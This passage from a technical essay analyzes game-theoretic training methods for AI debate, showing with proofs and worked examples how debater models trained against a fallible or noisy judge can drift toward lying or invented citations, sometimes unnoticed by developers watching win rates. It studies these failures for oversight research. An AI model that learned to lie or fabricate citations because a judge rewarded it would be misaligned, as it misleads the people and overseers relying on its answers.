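If τ shrinks and the magnet stays fixed, an honest starting model would remain the reference throughout and would still break ties at any τ above zero, but it would protect less against a mistaken judge as τ fell. A trailing magnet keeps τ at full strength, but the penalty increasingly pulls toward later policies instead of the starting model. After 100 updates at a trailing rate of 0.05, the starting model's weight in the magnet is 0.6%. Beyond that, it can influence the magnet only through the later policies that were regularized toward it.

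### How the method differs from regularized Nash dynamics

Regularized Nash dynamics includes the penalty in the rewards, while magnetic mirror descent includes it in the update. In a one-move game, both methods lead to the same regularized equilibrium. In a longer game, the action values in the basic form of magnetic mirror descent exclude the player's later penalties. The learner therefore converges as if a separate agent made each decision and were penalized only for that decision.

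This difference comes more from the choice of objective than from the algorithm. Sokota and colleagues also ran magnetic mirror descent on rewards that included a bonus for a player's own unpredictability and a penalty for its opponent's, and the updates still appeared to converge. The reward transformation of Perolat and colleagues amounts to the same thing when the reference is uniform.

The update penalty has some practical advantages over the transformed reward. The transformed reward includes the opponent's probabilities, so a learner has to know them, whereas in magnetic mirror descent each player needs only its own policy and payoffs. The earlier method also estimates a running total that can grow without limit, while magnetic mirror descent works with bounded quantities. In Leduc poker, the best result Perolat and colleagues reported was an exploitability of about 0.08 after 200,000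 iterations, a level Sokota and colleagues reached in fewer than 1,000.

In theory, regularized Nash dynamics holds the reference still until the players settle, then replaces it all at once. Each stage is a separate problem with exactly one solution, which makes the sequence of stages easier to analyze. A trailing magnet instead moves while the players are still adjusting. The user doesn't have to choose a stage length, and the objective never changes abruptly, but there is no sequence of solved problems on which to build a proof. DeepNash falls between the two because it blends in each new reference over half a stage.

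Holeček and Lisý (2026) write in *NashDreamer* that they know of no convergence result for magnetic mirror descent with a switched magnet or a shrinking penalty. The 2022 paper likewise left proofs for the shrinking penalty and the trailing magnet to future work. But the statement looks too pessimistic for a magnet replaced in stages, at least in one-move games.

The argument for staged replacement concerns the sequence of regularized equilibria, whichever algorithm finds them. The theorem of Sokota and colleagues covers any fixed magnet that gives every action some probability. The regularized equilibrium for such a magnet also gives every action some probability, so it can serve as the next magnet. Running magnetic mirror descent to convergence in every stage should therefore follow the same path toward a Nash equilibrium as regularized Nash dynamics. *Magnetic Preference Optimization*,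 a method for training language models, periodically replaces its magnet in this way. The argument doesn't establish how accurate each stage's solution must be, and it doesn't extend to sequential games in which a network updates each decision from estimated action values.

### Whether the reference needs to move at all

NashDreamer also provides one of the few recent comparisons between a fixed and a moving reference. The system learns a simulator of a game from real play, then trains its policies partly on simulated games. It can train them with either regularized Nash dynamics or magnetic mirror descent. Holeček and Lisý favored the first, partly because of its convergence guarantee, and ran the second with a fixed, uniform magnet.

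They tested both methods on a 13-card version of Goofspiel, in which players secretly bid cards for prizes, and on Battleship with a five-by-five board. They could not compute NashConv exactly in games this large, so they trained opponents against each finished policy and reported the best opponent's gain. A smaller gain is better, but each figure is only a lower bound on what a perfect opponent could gain.

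| Method | Goofspiel, 20,000 updates | Goofspiel, 30,000 updates | Battleship, 20,000 updates | Battleship, 30,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mirror descent, fixed magnet | 0.741 | 0.732 | 1.161 | 1.022 |
| The same inside NashDreamer | 0.791 | 0.763 | 0.969 | 0.817 |
| Regularized Nash dynamics, moving reference | 0.448 | 0.356 | 1.326 | 1.155 |
| The same inside NashDreamer | 0.250 | 0.168 | 1.184 | 1.169 |

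In Goofspiel, the moving reference did far better. The policy with the fixed magnet barely improved after 20,000 updates, which is consistent with a lasting bias. In Battleship, the fixed magnet did better, though results varied enough between training runs that the ranges overlap. In smaller games where Holeček and Lisý could compute NashConv exactly, magnetic mirror descent converged faster than regularized Nash dynamics.

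The Goofspiel result is weak evidence at best. Both methods had a nominal strength of 0.2, but magnetic mirror descent rescaled its payoff estimates, so their effective strengths differed. Holeček and Lisý did not tune the fixed-magnet method for each game and acknowledge that tuning would probably have improved it.

A much larger comparison favors the fixed reference. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) carried out about 7,000 training runs on five games, including Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 3×3 Dark Hex. These games have millions of decision points, but the team found a way to compute exploitability exactly in under two minutes. They suspected that magnetic mirror descent succeeded because of features it shares with ordinary policy-gradient methods. PPO, for example, also raises expected payoff and limits the size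 of each update, and it can include a bonus for entropy, or unpredictability, which is equivalent to a penalty for moving away from a uniform magnet.

The results supported them. PPO, a related method called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent performed about equally well. Regularized Nash dynamics matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. Rudolph and colleagues kept the weights on the entropy bonus and the update-size penalty constant throughout each run, so the successful methods had neither a moving reference nor regularization that weakened during training.

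The size of the entropy bonus mattered a great deal. The best weights were between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries set the default between 0 and 0.01. This probably explains much of PPO's poor performance in the 2022 experiments, where it ran with a library's default settings and so had almost nothing to stop it from cycling.

These results are strong evidence that a fixed reference of the right strength is enough to learn a good policy in games of this size. They are weaker evidence about whether moving the reference helps, because many runs in the moving-reference category may have had a fixed reference throughout. By default, regularized Nash dynamics replaced its reference every 50,000 steps. If these steps are training updates, as in DeepNash, a default run ended before its first replacement, because 10 million steps of play in batches of 256 make at most about 39,000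 updates. Rudolph and colleagues varied the batch size and the interval between replacements by up to a factor of eight in either direction, so some runs may have replaced the reference several times.

Training length also matters. Early tests suggested that every method was still improving after 10 million steps, and removing a small bias toward the magnet brings little benefit until the network's other errors are small enough for that bias to be the limiting factor. Rudolph and colleagues also caution that four of their five games are much alike, and that better settings for the methods that did worse may lie outside the range they searched.

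A uniform magnet is also unusually mild, because it favors no action over another and so only makes play somewhat too random. An honest language model strongly favors some answers over others, and in matching pennies the bias at a small τ grows in proportion to the magnet's log-odds. A τ that barely moves the equilibrium with a uniform magnet could therefore move it a long way with an honest model as the magnet.

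## Why a moving reference reaches exact equilibrium, and what the proofs assume

Perolat and colleagues proved that in games with many moves, each replacement brings the reference closer to a Nash equilibrium. For a matrix game, where each player makes one choice without seeing the other's, the proof takes a few lines of algebra.

### The central inequality

Let μ be a player's reference at the start of a stage. Let π be the player's policy at the regularized equilibrium, which becomes the next reference. Taking logarithms of the exponential formula gives

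τ · log( π(a)/μ(a) ) = Q(a) − c

Here Q(a) is the payoff of action a against the opponent's new policy, and c is the same for all of the player's actions. An equation that holds for every action also holds for any weighted average of them. Weighting the actions by π gives

τ · KL(π, μ) = V(π) − c

where V(π) is the expected payoff of π against the opponent's new policy. Now take any Nash equilibrium of the original game, write π* for the player's policy in it, and weight the actions by π* instead:

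τ · [ KL(π*, μ) − KL(π*, π) ] = V(π*) − c

Subtract the first average from the second and add the results for the two players. If D stands for the KL divergence summed over both players, then

D(π*, π) = D(π*, μ) − D(π, μ) − G/τ

G is the sum of V(π*) − V(π) over the two players, or how much they would gain in total if each switched alone to the equilibrium policy. It can't be negative. An equilibrium policy guarantees its player at least the equilibrium payoff, and the two players' equilibrium payoffs sum to zero, as do their payoffs under π. Dropping G leaves the central inequality:

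D(π*, π) ≤ D(π*, μ) − D(π, μ)

At each replacement, the divergence from any Nash equilibrium to the reference falls by at least the divergence between the new reference and the old one. In *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) give a similarly short proof for contests between language models. They point out that the inequality holds at any τ, so a developer can change τ between stages and never has to shrink it.

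The arithmetic holds in the matching pennies example, which began with both players showing heads 99.9% of the time. The divergence from the equilibrium to the first reference is 5.52. The first stage moves the reference by 4.90, and the remaining divergence is 0.62. The inequality is an equality here because G is zero. When an equilibrium policy uses every action, the payoff is the same whatever the opponent does.

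Convergence follows in two steps. First, the reference's total movement over all stages can't exceed the divergence at the start, which is finite if the first reference gives some probability to every action the equilibrium uses. The movement at each stage must therefore shrink toward zero. Second, as with the trailing magnet, a reference that has stopped moving is an exact Nash equilibrium if it uses every action.

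The reference could still approach a policy that omits some action. The exponential formula can't raise an action's probability from zero, so such a policy can be a fixed point without being an equilibrium. This can't happen if some equilibrium uses every action. The divergence from that equilibrium to the reference would grow without limit if any action's probability went to zero, but by the inequality it can only fall.

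The same algebra also bounds the loss from a poor starting reference. If we replace π* with a policy that always plays some action b and sum over the stages, we find that a player could have gained at most τ · log(1/μ₀(b)) in total by playing b instead, where μ₀ is the first reference. If μ₀ gives b a probability of one in a million and τ is 0.2, the total gain is at most 2.8, however many stages there are.

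### A proximal point method

Optimization theorists call this kind of scheme a proximal point method, which solves a hard problem by repeatedly solving an easier version that penalizes distance from the previous answer. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, credit the method to papers by Martinet (1970) and Rockafellar (1976). Liu and colleagues connect the version for games to what Nemirovski (2004) called the conceptual prox-method. The name fits because solving each penalized problem exactly can be as hard as solving the original one.

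A stage resembles one large learning step of size 1/τ, except that each player responds to the opponent's new policy instead of the old one. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies with τ = 0.2, an ordinary step of this size multiplies the distance from equilibrium by about 5.1, while a stage divides it by the same factor. Exploitability fell by about this factor in the last stage calculated earlier, from 0.024 to 0.005.

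A larger τ makes each stage easier to solve but shortens the step, so the method needs more stages. In matching pennies with τ = 1, each stage divides the distance to equilibrium by only about 1.4.

### Equilibria that never lie

The 2020 convergence theorem of Perolat and colleagues requires every Nash equilibrium to give every action positive probability. Matching pennies, for example, satisfies this condition. An oversight game violates it if the game has the equilibrium its designer hopes for, in which a debater never lies, because lying then has zero probability. Perolat and colleagues conjectured that the result holds without the condition but could not prove it.

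In a matrix game, the condition also implies that there is only one equilibrium. Suppose there were two, with different policies x and x′ for one of the players. Equilibrium policies in a zero-sum game are interchangeable, so x and x′ are both in equilibrium with the same opponent policy y. Since y uses every action, all of the opponent's actions earn the same payoff against x, and likewise against x′, so they also do against every policy on the straight line through x and x′. Since x uses every action, all of the player's actions earn the same payoff against y, so every policy on the line is a best response to y. Every policy on the line is therefore in equilibrium with y. But the line eventually reaches a policy that gives some action zero probability, which contradicts the condition.

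The theorem therefore says nothing about a choice among several equilibria, which is where an honest reference could break ties.

A small game shows both problems. A debater either answers honestly or lies, and an opponent either challenges the answer or lets it pass. An honest answer scores 0 either way. A lie gains the debater a point if it passes and loses a point if it is challenged. The opponent's payoffs are the reverse. In every equilibrium the debater never lies and the opponent challenges at least half the time. Any such rate of challenging gives an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many, and the 2020 theorem covers none of them.

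Staged replacement still works in this game. The table shows the solutions for τ = 0.2 when the first reference has an honest debater and a lax opponent.

| Reference after | Debater is honest | Opponent challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 95.0% | 10.0% |
| Stage 1 | 83.5% | 36.7% |
| Stage 2 | 91.5% | 57.6% |
| Stage 3 | 97.6% | 63.3% |
| Stage 4 | 99.4% | 64.6% |

With a fixed reference, the debater would keep lying 16.5% of the time, as at the end of stage 1. Moving the reference brings lying down to zero, and the opponent's rate of challenging settles at about 65%. The debater still becomes less honest in the first stage, because the opponent challenges too rarely to deter lying. The inequality allows this because it applies to the sum over both players, and the opponent's improvement outweighs the debater's decline.

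### Proofs that drop the condition

In *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) state a convergence result without the condition on equilibria. The first reference can be any policy that gives every action some probability. They state in Lemma 3.3 that the KL divergence to the reference from the nearest equilibrium strictly falls at every stage until the reference is itself an equilibrium. They conclude in Theorem 3.4 that the sequence of references converges to a Nash equilibrium. They credit this use of staged references to Perolat and colleagues and to a 2023 paper by Meng and colleagues, which also works by transforming the rewards.

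Wang and colleagues also write that a two-player constant-sum game has a unique equilibrium, which is true of the regularized game but false in general. If a judge rates the only two possible answers equally, every policy is an equilibrium. The mistake does not undermine the lemma or the theorem, because both refer to a set of equilibria.

The proofs need repair in two places. The proof of Lemma 3.3 uses the KL divergence with its arguments in the wrong order, though a later lemma in the same paper supplies the correct inequality. The proof of Theorem 3.4 assumes, without justification, that the divergence falls by at least some fixed amount in every stage that starts at a given distance from equilibrium. In the lying game, consider a debater who never lies facing an opponent who lets 90% of answers pass. This is not an equilibrium, since the debater would do better by lying. But the formula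 can't raise the probability of lying from zero, so neither strategy changes and the divergence doesn't fall. A sequence that starts with some lying never reaches this point exactly, but the proof doesn't rule out its getting closer and closer.

The term G, which the central inequality discards, closes the gap. In one equilibrium, the opponent challenges 75% of the time. A lie loses half a point on average against that opponent, so G is half the debater's probability of lying. G/τ summed over all stages can't exceed the divergence from this equilibrium to the first reference in the table, which is 1.24. The debater's probabilities of lying therefore sum to at most 0.50 over all stages (the actual total is about 0.28), so the probability of lying goes to zero. The opponent therefore can't settle on letting most answers pass, because then lying would become more likely at every stage.

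The same reasoning covers every matrix game, though the proof has more details to track. A classical result in linear programming guarantees that each such game has an equilibrium against which every action that no equilibrium uses does strictly worse than the rest. The probabilities of these actions go to zero, as the probability of lying does, and the reference converges to an equilibrium. The conjecture of Perolat and colleagues is therefore correct for matrix games when each stage is solved exactly.

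Liu and colleagues take a middle position. Their theorem allows several equilibria but requires at least one that uses every answer the starting model can give. They call this assumption mild, and it is weaker than some in earlier work on language models, but it is hard to believe of a real model. A language model gives some tiny probability to gibberish, and no equilibrium includes an answer that does worse than some sensible answer against every opponent.

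### Stages that stop early

All these results assume that the players solve each stage exactly. When a stage ends after a set number of updates, as in DeepNash, any error becomes part of the next reference.

*COMAL* proves that the policy still converges to an equilibrium when each stage is solved only approximately, provided that the KL divergence from the exact solution of stage t to the approximate one is at most a constant divided by t⁴. This bound keeps the total effect of the errors finite. Because the inner algorithm converges exponentially fast, the number of updates per stage has to grow only in proportion to log t.

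The constant is extremely small, though. If the equilibrium gives its least-used answer a probability of 5%, the theorem requires an error below 10⁻³⁸ in the first stage. A computer with exact payoffs and τ = 0.2 could reach that in a few thousand updates, but no learner could reach it from sampled debates. The theorem shows that exact solutions aren't essential in principle, but its constant doesn't help in choosing how long a stage should be in practice.

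Wang and colleagues state that their method converges even when each stage ends after a fixed number of updates. Their proof lets the stage length go to infinity, so it doesn't establish this for any particular length. They also prove that the gap to equilibrium shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of stages. But that proof replaces the KL divergence with squared Euclidean distance, which isn't the penalty they use to train language models.

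*Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games* (2023) analyzes finite stages more directly. It calls the reference a slingshot strategy and replaces it with the current policy at fixed intervals. The paper shows that longer stages bring the next reference closer to the exact solution, and that the change from one reference to the next becomes negligible as replacements accumulate. Together, these results bound how far the latest reference is from equilibrium. This part of the analysis assumes that each player learns the exact payoff of every action (full feedback) and that the step size is below a limit that depends on the penalty's strength.

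### Noisy payoffs

In a debate, a learner sees individual verdicts instead of exact probabilities of winning. Tiapkin and colleagues prove that their method converges with high probability from such samples, but to the regularized equilibrium for a fixed reference, which is still biased away from the exact equilibrium. The bias remains because the method keeps a permanent penalty toward the fixed reference while adding a second penalty toward a moving one.

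The proof relies on the permanent penalty to limit how errors build up. If the penalty has strength β and every stage leaves a squared error of ε in the conditions for an exact solution, the proof bounds the final policy's KL divergence from the target by 2ε/β². With ε = 0.0001, this bound is 0.02 for β = 0.1 but 2 for β = 0.01. It becomes useless as β approaches zero, and β is zero when a moving reference is used alone. Errors may build up less than this without a permanent penalty, but this proof doesn't show that they do.

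Tiapkin and colleagues also need larger and larger batches of comparisons as training goes on. They measure a policy against its best-responding opponent, which changes whenever the policy does. This adds noise that training on a fixed objective doesn't have. Halving the error takes about four times as many comparisons for a single question with a separate adjustable score for each answer, and about sixteen times as many for many questions under their weaker assumptions.

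Their analysis extends to policies with shared parameters, as in neural networks. The extension assumes that training can't get stuck at a bad policy where the gradient vanishes, and nobody knows whether this holds for large language models. It also leaves a residual error for whatever the network can't represent.

### Debates with many turns

Perolat and colleagues extend the inequality to sequential games by summing the KL divergence over all decisions, each weighted by the probability that the player's own equilibrium policy would lead there, ignoring the chances that depend on other players. Decisions the equilibrium policy never reaches get zero weight. So if an equilibrium debater never lies, the inequality for that equilibrium doesn't constrain how the debater behaves after telling a lie.

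The proof also depends on how Perolat and colleagues scale the penalty. At each decision, they divide it by the probability that the other players and chance would let the game get that far. This cancels the opponent's influence on the weights, so the divergence left at the end of one stage equals the divergence at the start of the next, and the stages can be summed. But the penalty becomes very large in positions that opponents rarely allow, which makes it hard to estimate from sampled games.

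For zero-sum games, a second form omits the division and is better suited to learning from samples. The players provably converge to the regularized equilibrium under this form too, if the reference is fixed. The theorem about replacing the reference uses the first form. Its proof doesn't apply to the second, because there the weights depend on the opponent's latest policy and change from stage to stage. The practical form of the method therefore lacks a complete proof for long games, even without the errors a neural network adds.

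### When the judge is also learning

The inequality requires G to be nonnegative, which the proof derives from the game being zero-sum. Perolat and colleagues prove their theorem for a broader class that they call monotone games. Suppose each player considers switching from one policy to another. In a monotone game, the sum of their individual gains from switching is no larger when each player's opponents have already switched than when they haven't. The class includes multiplayer games in which every pair of players interacts through a zero-sum game.

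A debate before a frozen judge is zero-sum. Training the judge as well adds a third player, whose reward for correct verdicts is not the negative of anyone else's. The judge then shares an interest with whichever debater is right, which can break monotonicity.

Suppose an honest debater can send one of two signals, and the judge must guess which. Both score a point if the guess is right. If both start by choosing at random, neither can gain by deviating alone, so they are at a Nash equilibrium. In a monotone game, the next stage would have to leave them there. At τ = 0.2, however, this game has three regularized equilibria: the random one, and two in which both players favor the same signal, each choosing it 99.3% of the time. If training finds one of those two, the divergence from the original equilibrium rises from zero to about 3.6.

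The new convention is better for both players, so the outcome isn't necessarily bad when the inequality fails. But the proof no longer guarantees convergence, or even that each stage has only one solution. Alternating between training the debaters and training the judge avoids this problem within each period, but the debaters' game changes whenever the judge does, so an equilibrium they were approaching under the old judge may not be one under the new judge.

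### What "unbiased" means

Removing the penalty's bias gives an exact result for the game the developer specified, including any errors the judge makes. Wang and colleagues describe convergence to the equilibrium of the "original game" as a way to reflect true human preferences. In their experiments, that game is scored by a preference model, a language model trained on people's comparisons. If this model scores confident falsehoods above hesitant truths, the exact equilibrium will reflect that. *COMAL* guarantees a win rate of at least 50% against any other policy, but those wins are likewise determined by whichever preference model is used.

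In the lying game, suppose the opponent always challenges but the judge upholds only 45% of challenges to a lie. A lie then wins a point 55% of the time and loses one 45% of the time, for an average gain of 0.1. Honesty still earns 0, so the only equilibrium is to lie every time.

With τ = 0.2 and a fixed reference that is honest 95% of the time, the debater remains honest 92% of the time. With a moving reference, each stage lowers the debater's log-odds of honesty by another 0.5. The debater is honest less than half the time after six stages and less than 0.1% of the time after twenty. The central inequality holds at every stage, because the policy moves steadily closer to the equilibrium of a game that rewards lying.

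## What survives of the starting reference

In the lying game with an unreliable judge, each stage lowered the debater's log-odds of honesty by 0.5, whatever they had been before. In any game with a moving reference, each stage similarly adds to or subtracts from the starting reference's preference for honest answers, but never erases it.

### Adding up the stages

Let L₀ be the honesty log-odds under the starting reference and L₁, L₂ and so on the log-odds at the end of each stage. The reference in stage k is the solution of stage k − 1, so the formula for a regularized equilibrium gives

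L_k = L_{k−1} + ΔQ_k/τ

Here ΔQ_k is the honest answer's advantage in payoff over the dishonest one, against the opponent's policy at the end of stage k. Substituting each stage into the next gives, after K stages,

L_K = L₀ + ( ΔQ₁ + ΔQ₂ + … + ΔQ_K )/τ

The starting preference L₀ keeps its full value however often the reference changes. A fixed reference adds only one advantage to L₀, but each change of reference adds another, and the sum of these advantages can grow without limit.

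A trailing magnet obeys nearly the same rule. Let r be the trailing rate, η the step size and M the magnet's log-odds. Under the update formula of Sokota and colleagues, M + (r/τη)·L changes only when one answer has an advantage, and then by r·ΔQ/τ. If the policy and the magnet converge, they therefore end at L₀ + ΣΔQ/(τ/r + 1/η), where the sum is over all updates. The divisor is 30 with their settings. The starting model's direct weight in the magnet soon becomes negligible, but if the two answers always tie, the policy keeps all of its initial log-odds, because each update carries them over to the next policy.

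If the advantage is the same in every stage, the sum is K·ΔQ/τ = ΔQ/(τ/K). So K stages at strength τ produce the same policy as a single fixed reference at strength τ/K. For example, forty stages at τ = 0.2 have the same effect as keeping the original reference and cutting τ to 0.005.

Optimization theorists have known a general version of this for some time. In *Dual Convergence of the Proximal Point Method with Bregman Distances*, Cruz Neto, Ferreira and colleagues (2004) study linear programs, which have no opponent and fixed payoffs. They show that stages with strengths τ₁, …, τ_K end at the same point as a single stage of strength τ, where 1/τ = 1/τ₁ + … + 1/τ_K. To guarantee convergence, they require this sum to grow without limit. Under the same condition, a constant advantage for lying, however small, eventually outweighs any finite preference for honesty. If a developer started at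 τ = 0.2 and doubled it after every stage, the whole infinite sequence would be equivalent to keeping the starting reference fixed at τ = 0.1. That would preserve most of the honesty, but the bias would remain.

Müller, Çaycı and Montúfar (2024), in *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients*, describe the corresponding result for learning without a penalty, which for a single decision follows the replicator dynamics. When payoffs are fixed, training this way in continuous time for a period t gives the same policy as a KL penalty of strength 1/t toward the starting point. Forty stages at τ = 0.2 are therefore also equivalent to 200 units of unpenalized training, so with fixed payoffs a moving reference offers no more protection than stopping unpenalized training at that point.

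The equivalence no longer holds when the opponent responds. In the matching pennies example, four stages at τ = 0.2 reduced exploitability to 0.005, while a fixed reference at τ = 0.05 would leave it at about 0.17. The advantage of heads changes sign as the opponent adjusts, so the terms in the sum largely cancel, and the policy settles near the equilibrium. A moving reference helps in such games, but when the advantage always has the same sign, moving the reference only weakens the penalty.

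This picture doesn't change much when a debate has many turns or a stage stops before the players settle. With many turns, the rule applies to each decision separately, but under regularized Nash dynamics the advantage includes the penalties that each answer would lead to later. When a stage stops early, the log-odds move only part of the way, so short stages slow the loss of honesty but don't stop it. For example, with magnetic mirror descent at τ = η = 0.2 and a constant advantage, a stage of 18 updates covers about half the distance.

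### Two debaters and a fallible judge

Suppose two debaters each either argue honestly or lie. If one is honest and the other lies, the judge picks the honest one with probability p. If both are honest or both lie, each wins with probability 1/2. A debater's payoff is its chance of winning.

Against an honest opponent, a player wins half the time by being honest and with probability 1 − p by lying, so the advantage of honesty is p − 0.5. Against a lying opponent, the player wins with probability p by being honest and half the time by lying, which gives the same advantage. Because the advantage doesn't depend on what the opponent does, the τ/K rule applies exactly.

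In this example, both debaters start from a reference that is honest 99% of the time (log-odds 4.60), and τ is 0.2. The table gives the probability of honesty.

| Judge picks the honest side | Fixed reference | Moving, 10 stages | Moving, 18 stages | Moving, 40 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% of the time | 98.7% | 89% | 52% | 0.4% |
| 50% of the time | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 55% of the time | 99.2% | 99.92% | 99.99% | Over 99.9999% |

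When p is 0.55, the only equilibrium is for both debaters to be honest. With the fixed reference, they still lie 0.8% of the time, and moving the reference removes this lying. The improvement is small, because an always-honest opponent could exploit those lies to raise its win rate by only 0.04 percentage points.

When p is 0.45, the only equilibrium is for both debaters to lie. Each stage subtracts 0.25 from the log-odds of honesty, and after 19 stages the debaters lie more often than not. A developer who watched only the win rates would not notice, because the debaters change together and each wins half its debates throughout.

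Moving the reference in this game can lose far more honesty than it can gain, because the starting reference is already 99% honest. If the judge is slightly better than chance, honesty rises by less than one percentage point, but if the judge is slightly worse than chance, honesty eventually falls to zero.

A more honest starting model helps less than one might expect. The number of stages until lying becomes as likely as honesty is τ·L₀ divided by the size of the judge's bias. Raising initial honesty from 99% to 99.9% cuts initial lying tenfold but increases that number only from about 18 to about 28. With as many stages as DeepNash had, each solved exactly at τ = 0.2, a judge who picked the honest side 49.4% of the time would turn a 99% honest debater into one that usually lies.

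Honesty gained in training delays a later decline in the same way as honesty present at the start. Suppose the judge picks the honest side 55% of the time for 40 stages and then, perhaps because the questions get harder, 45% of the time. The debaters will take another 40 stages to return to 99% honesty, and about 18 more before they are as likely to lie as to be honest. With a fixed reference, honesty would drop to 98.7% as soon as the debaters settled under the new conditions, and it would stay there.

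A debater can learn to be honest on some questions and not on others, so a judge's average accuracy isn't enough to predict whether honesty survives either. Suppose p is 0.55 on nine questions in ten and 0.45 on the tenth, and that the debaters learn each kind separately. A fixed reference gives 99.2% honesty overall, while a moving reference gives 90% after 40 stages, with nearly all the lies on the questions where p is 0.45. A neural network shares parameters between questions, so honesty learned on the first kind might carry over to the second, or lying learned on the second might carry over to the first.

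### What noise does to a tie

When p is 0.5, every policy is an equilibrium, and the exact calculation leaves the debaters 99% honest however many times the reference is replaced. The starting reference therefore still acts as a tie-breaker in theory. In practice, a learner has to estimate the advantage from a sample of debates, and the error in each estimate is added to the sum along with the advantage.

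An error shifts the log-odds only until the estimate improves if the reference is fixed. When the reference moves, the shifted policy becomes the next reference and nothing in a tied game corrects the shift, so the log-odds follow a random walk. If the errors are independent with standard deviation s, the total shift after K stages has standard deviation s·√K/τ.

Suppose each stage estimates the advantage on a given question from 25 debates between an honest side and a lying one. The standard deviation s is then 0.1, and each stage shifts the log-odds up or down by about 0.5. After 100 stages, the standard deviation of the total shift is 5, which is larger than the initial log-odds of 4.60. There is an 18% chance that the debater now lies more often than not on that question. Over many such questions, average honesty falls from 99% to about 81%, even though the judge has no bias. This happens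 because the walk is symmetric in log-odds, but honesty that starts at 99% can rise by at most one percentage point and can fall by much more. With a fixed reference and the same noise, average honesty would be 98.9%.

Increasing the sample to 2,500 debates per question in each stage would reduce the standard deviation after 100 stages from 5 to 0.5. In the long run, a biased judge is a worse problem than noise, because the effect of bias grows in proportion to the number of stages, while the effect of noise grows only with the square root of that number. With 25 debates per question in each stage and p at 0.45, the cumulative bias equals the standard deviation of the noise after four stages and exceeds it after that.

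*The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) proves a general result about this kind of drift. It adds random shocks to each player's running payoff totals in follow-the-regularized-leader, the rule behind the cycling in plain self-play. In any game and at any level of noise, each player's policy comes arbitrarily close, in finite time, to always playing a single action. It need not stay there, but it keeps returning close to some such policy. So if honesty and lying are tied, a debater who trains for long enough will at some point lie almost all the time.

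Their result also covers zero-sum games like matching pennies, where they find that noise disrupts the usual circling and makes play drift toward the extremes on average. A moving reference should do better in that game because each exact stage brings the players much closer to equilibrium, so old errors fade quickly. Errors accumulate in choices where no difference in payoff corrects them, and those are the choices for which a developer was relying on the reference.

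A permanent penalty toward a fixed reference does correct them. *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (2025) contrasts ordinary zero-sum games, where noisy learning drifts toward the extremes on average, with strongly monotone games, where it stays concentrated around the equilibrium. In a strongly monotone game, the pull back toward the equilibrium grows as players move away from it. Sokota and colleagues use the fact that a fixed KL penalty gives a zero-sum game this property.

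### The closest equilibrium

The two-debater game has one equilibrium unless p is 0.5, in which case every pair of strategies is an equilibrium. In games between these extremes, payoffs determine some of a player's choices and leave others open. If at least one equilibrium uses every action, a moving reference converges to the equilibrium with the smallest KL divergence to the starting reference.

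The proof starts from the identity behind the central inequality, for a stage that takes the reference from μ to π:

D(π*, π) = D(π*, μ) − D(π, μ) − G/τ

Here π* can be any equilibrium, and G is again the players' total gain from each switching alone to it. The first step is to show that G is zero. Equilibrium policies in a zero-sum game are interchangeable, so one player's policy from any equilibrium also forms an equilibrium with the other player's policy from the equilibrium that uses every action. Since the second player uses every action, all of that player's actions must earn the same payoff against the first player's policy. Every equilibrium policy therefore earns its player exactly the equilibrium payoff, whatever the opponent does, and because the game is zero-sum, G is zero.

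The identity now implies that each stage reduces the divergence by D(π, μ), whichever equilibrium we choose. If one equilibrium starts 0.3 further from the reference than another, it remains 0.3 further after every stage. The references converge to some equilibrium, so its divergence goes to zero. Since divergences cannot be negative, no other equilibrium can have started closer to the reference.

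Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove the same result for an algorithm that has no reference policy and avoids cycling by using the latest payoffs to predict the next ones. Under the same assumption about equilibria, they show that the equilibrium closest to the current policy never changes during training, so they can predict the end point from the starting policy. They note that a uniform start leads to the most random equilibrium, the one with the highest entropy. The uniform first reference of Perolat and colleagues would have the same effect in a game with several equilibria of this kind.

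Researchers call this kind of tendency implicit bias, which means that an algorithm ends at a particular solution when many are equally good. On a system of linear equations with many solutions, ordinary gradient descent ends at the one nearest the start in straight-line distance. *Entropic Mirror Descent for Linear Systems* (2025) explains that mirror descent, the family that includes magnetic mirror descent, does the same with a different measure of distance, such as the KL divergence. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) gives an earlier theorem of this type. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Sensing via Mirror Descent* (2021) uses much the same argument as above, that each update brings the learner closer to all the best solutions by the same amount. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024)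 extends the idea to problems with many steps, using a divergence suited to them.

The closest equilibrium is not always the most honest one. Suppose a debater chooses between two lines of argument, A and B, and the opponent does better by preparing for the line the debater chooses, as in matching pennies. Either line can come with a genuine or an invented citation, and the judge can't tell the difference. At equilibrium, the debater uses each line half the time, and the payoffs don't depend on whether the citations are genuine.

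| Argument and citation | Starting reference | After convergence |
|---|---|---|
| A, genuine | 89.1% | 49.5% |
| A, invented | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| B, genuine | 8% | 40% |
| B, invented | 2% | 10% |

Within each line of argument, the ratio of genuine to invented citations stays at its starting value, 99 to 1 for A and 4 to 1 for B. But the overall share of genuine citations falls from 97.1% to 89.5%, because the debater has to use B more often in the game, and the starting model invented citations more often with B. A developer who measured honesty only on the starting model's usual behavior would have missed this drop.

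There is some evidence that large language models also end up at nearby solutions. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools. They compared reinforcement learning, with a reward for success and no KL penalty, to supervised training on example answers. When the two methods performed similarly on the new task, the model trained by reinforcement learning kept far more of its earlier abilities. The tests of those abilities included TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. How much a model forgot depended mainly on its KL divergence from the original model on the new task, and a simple curve based on that divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

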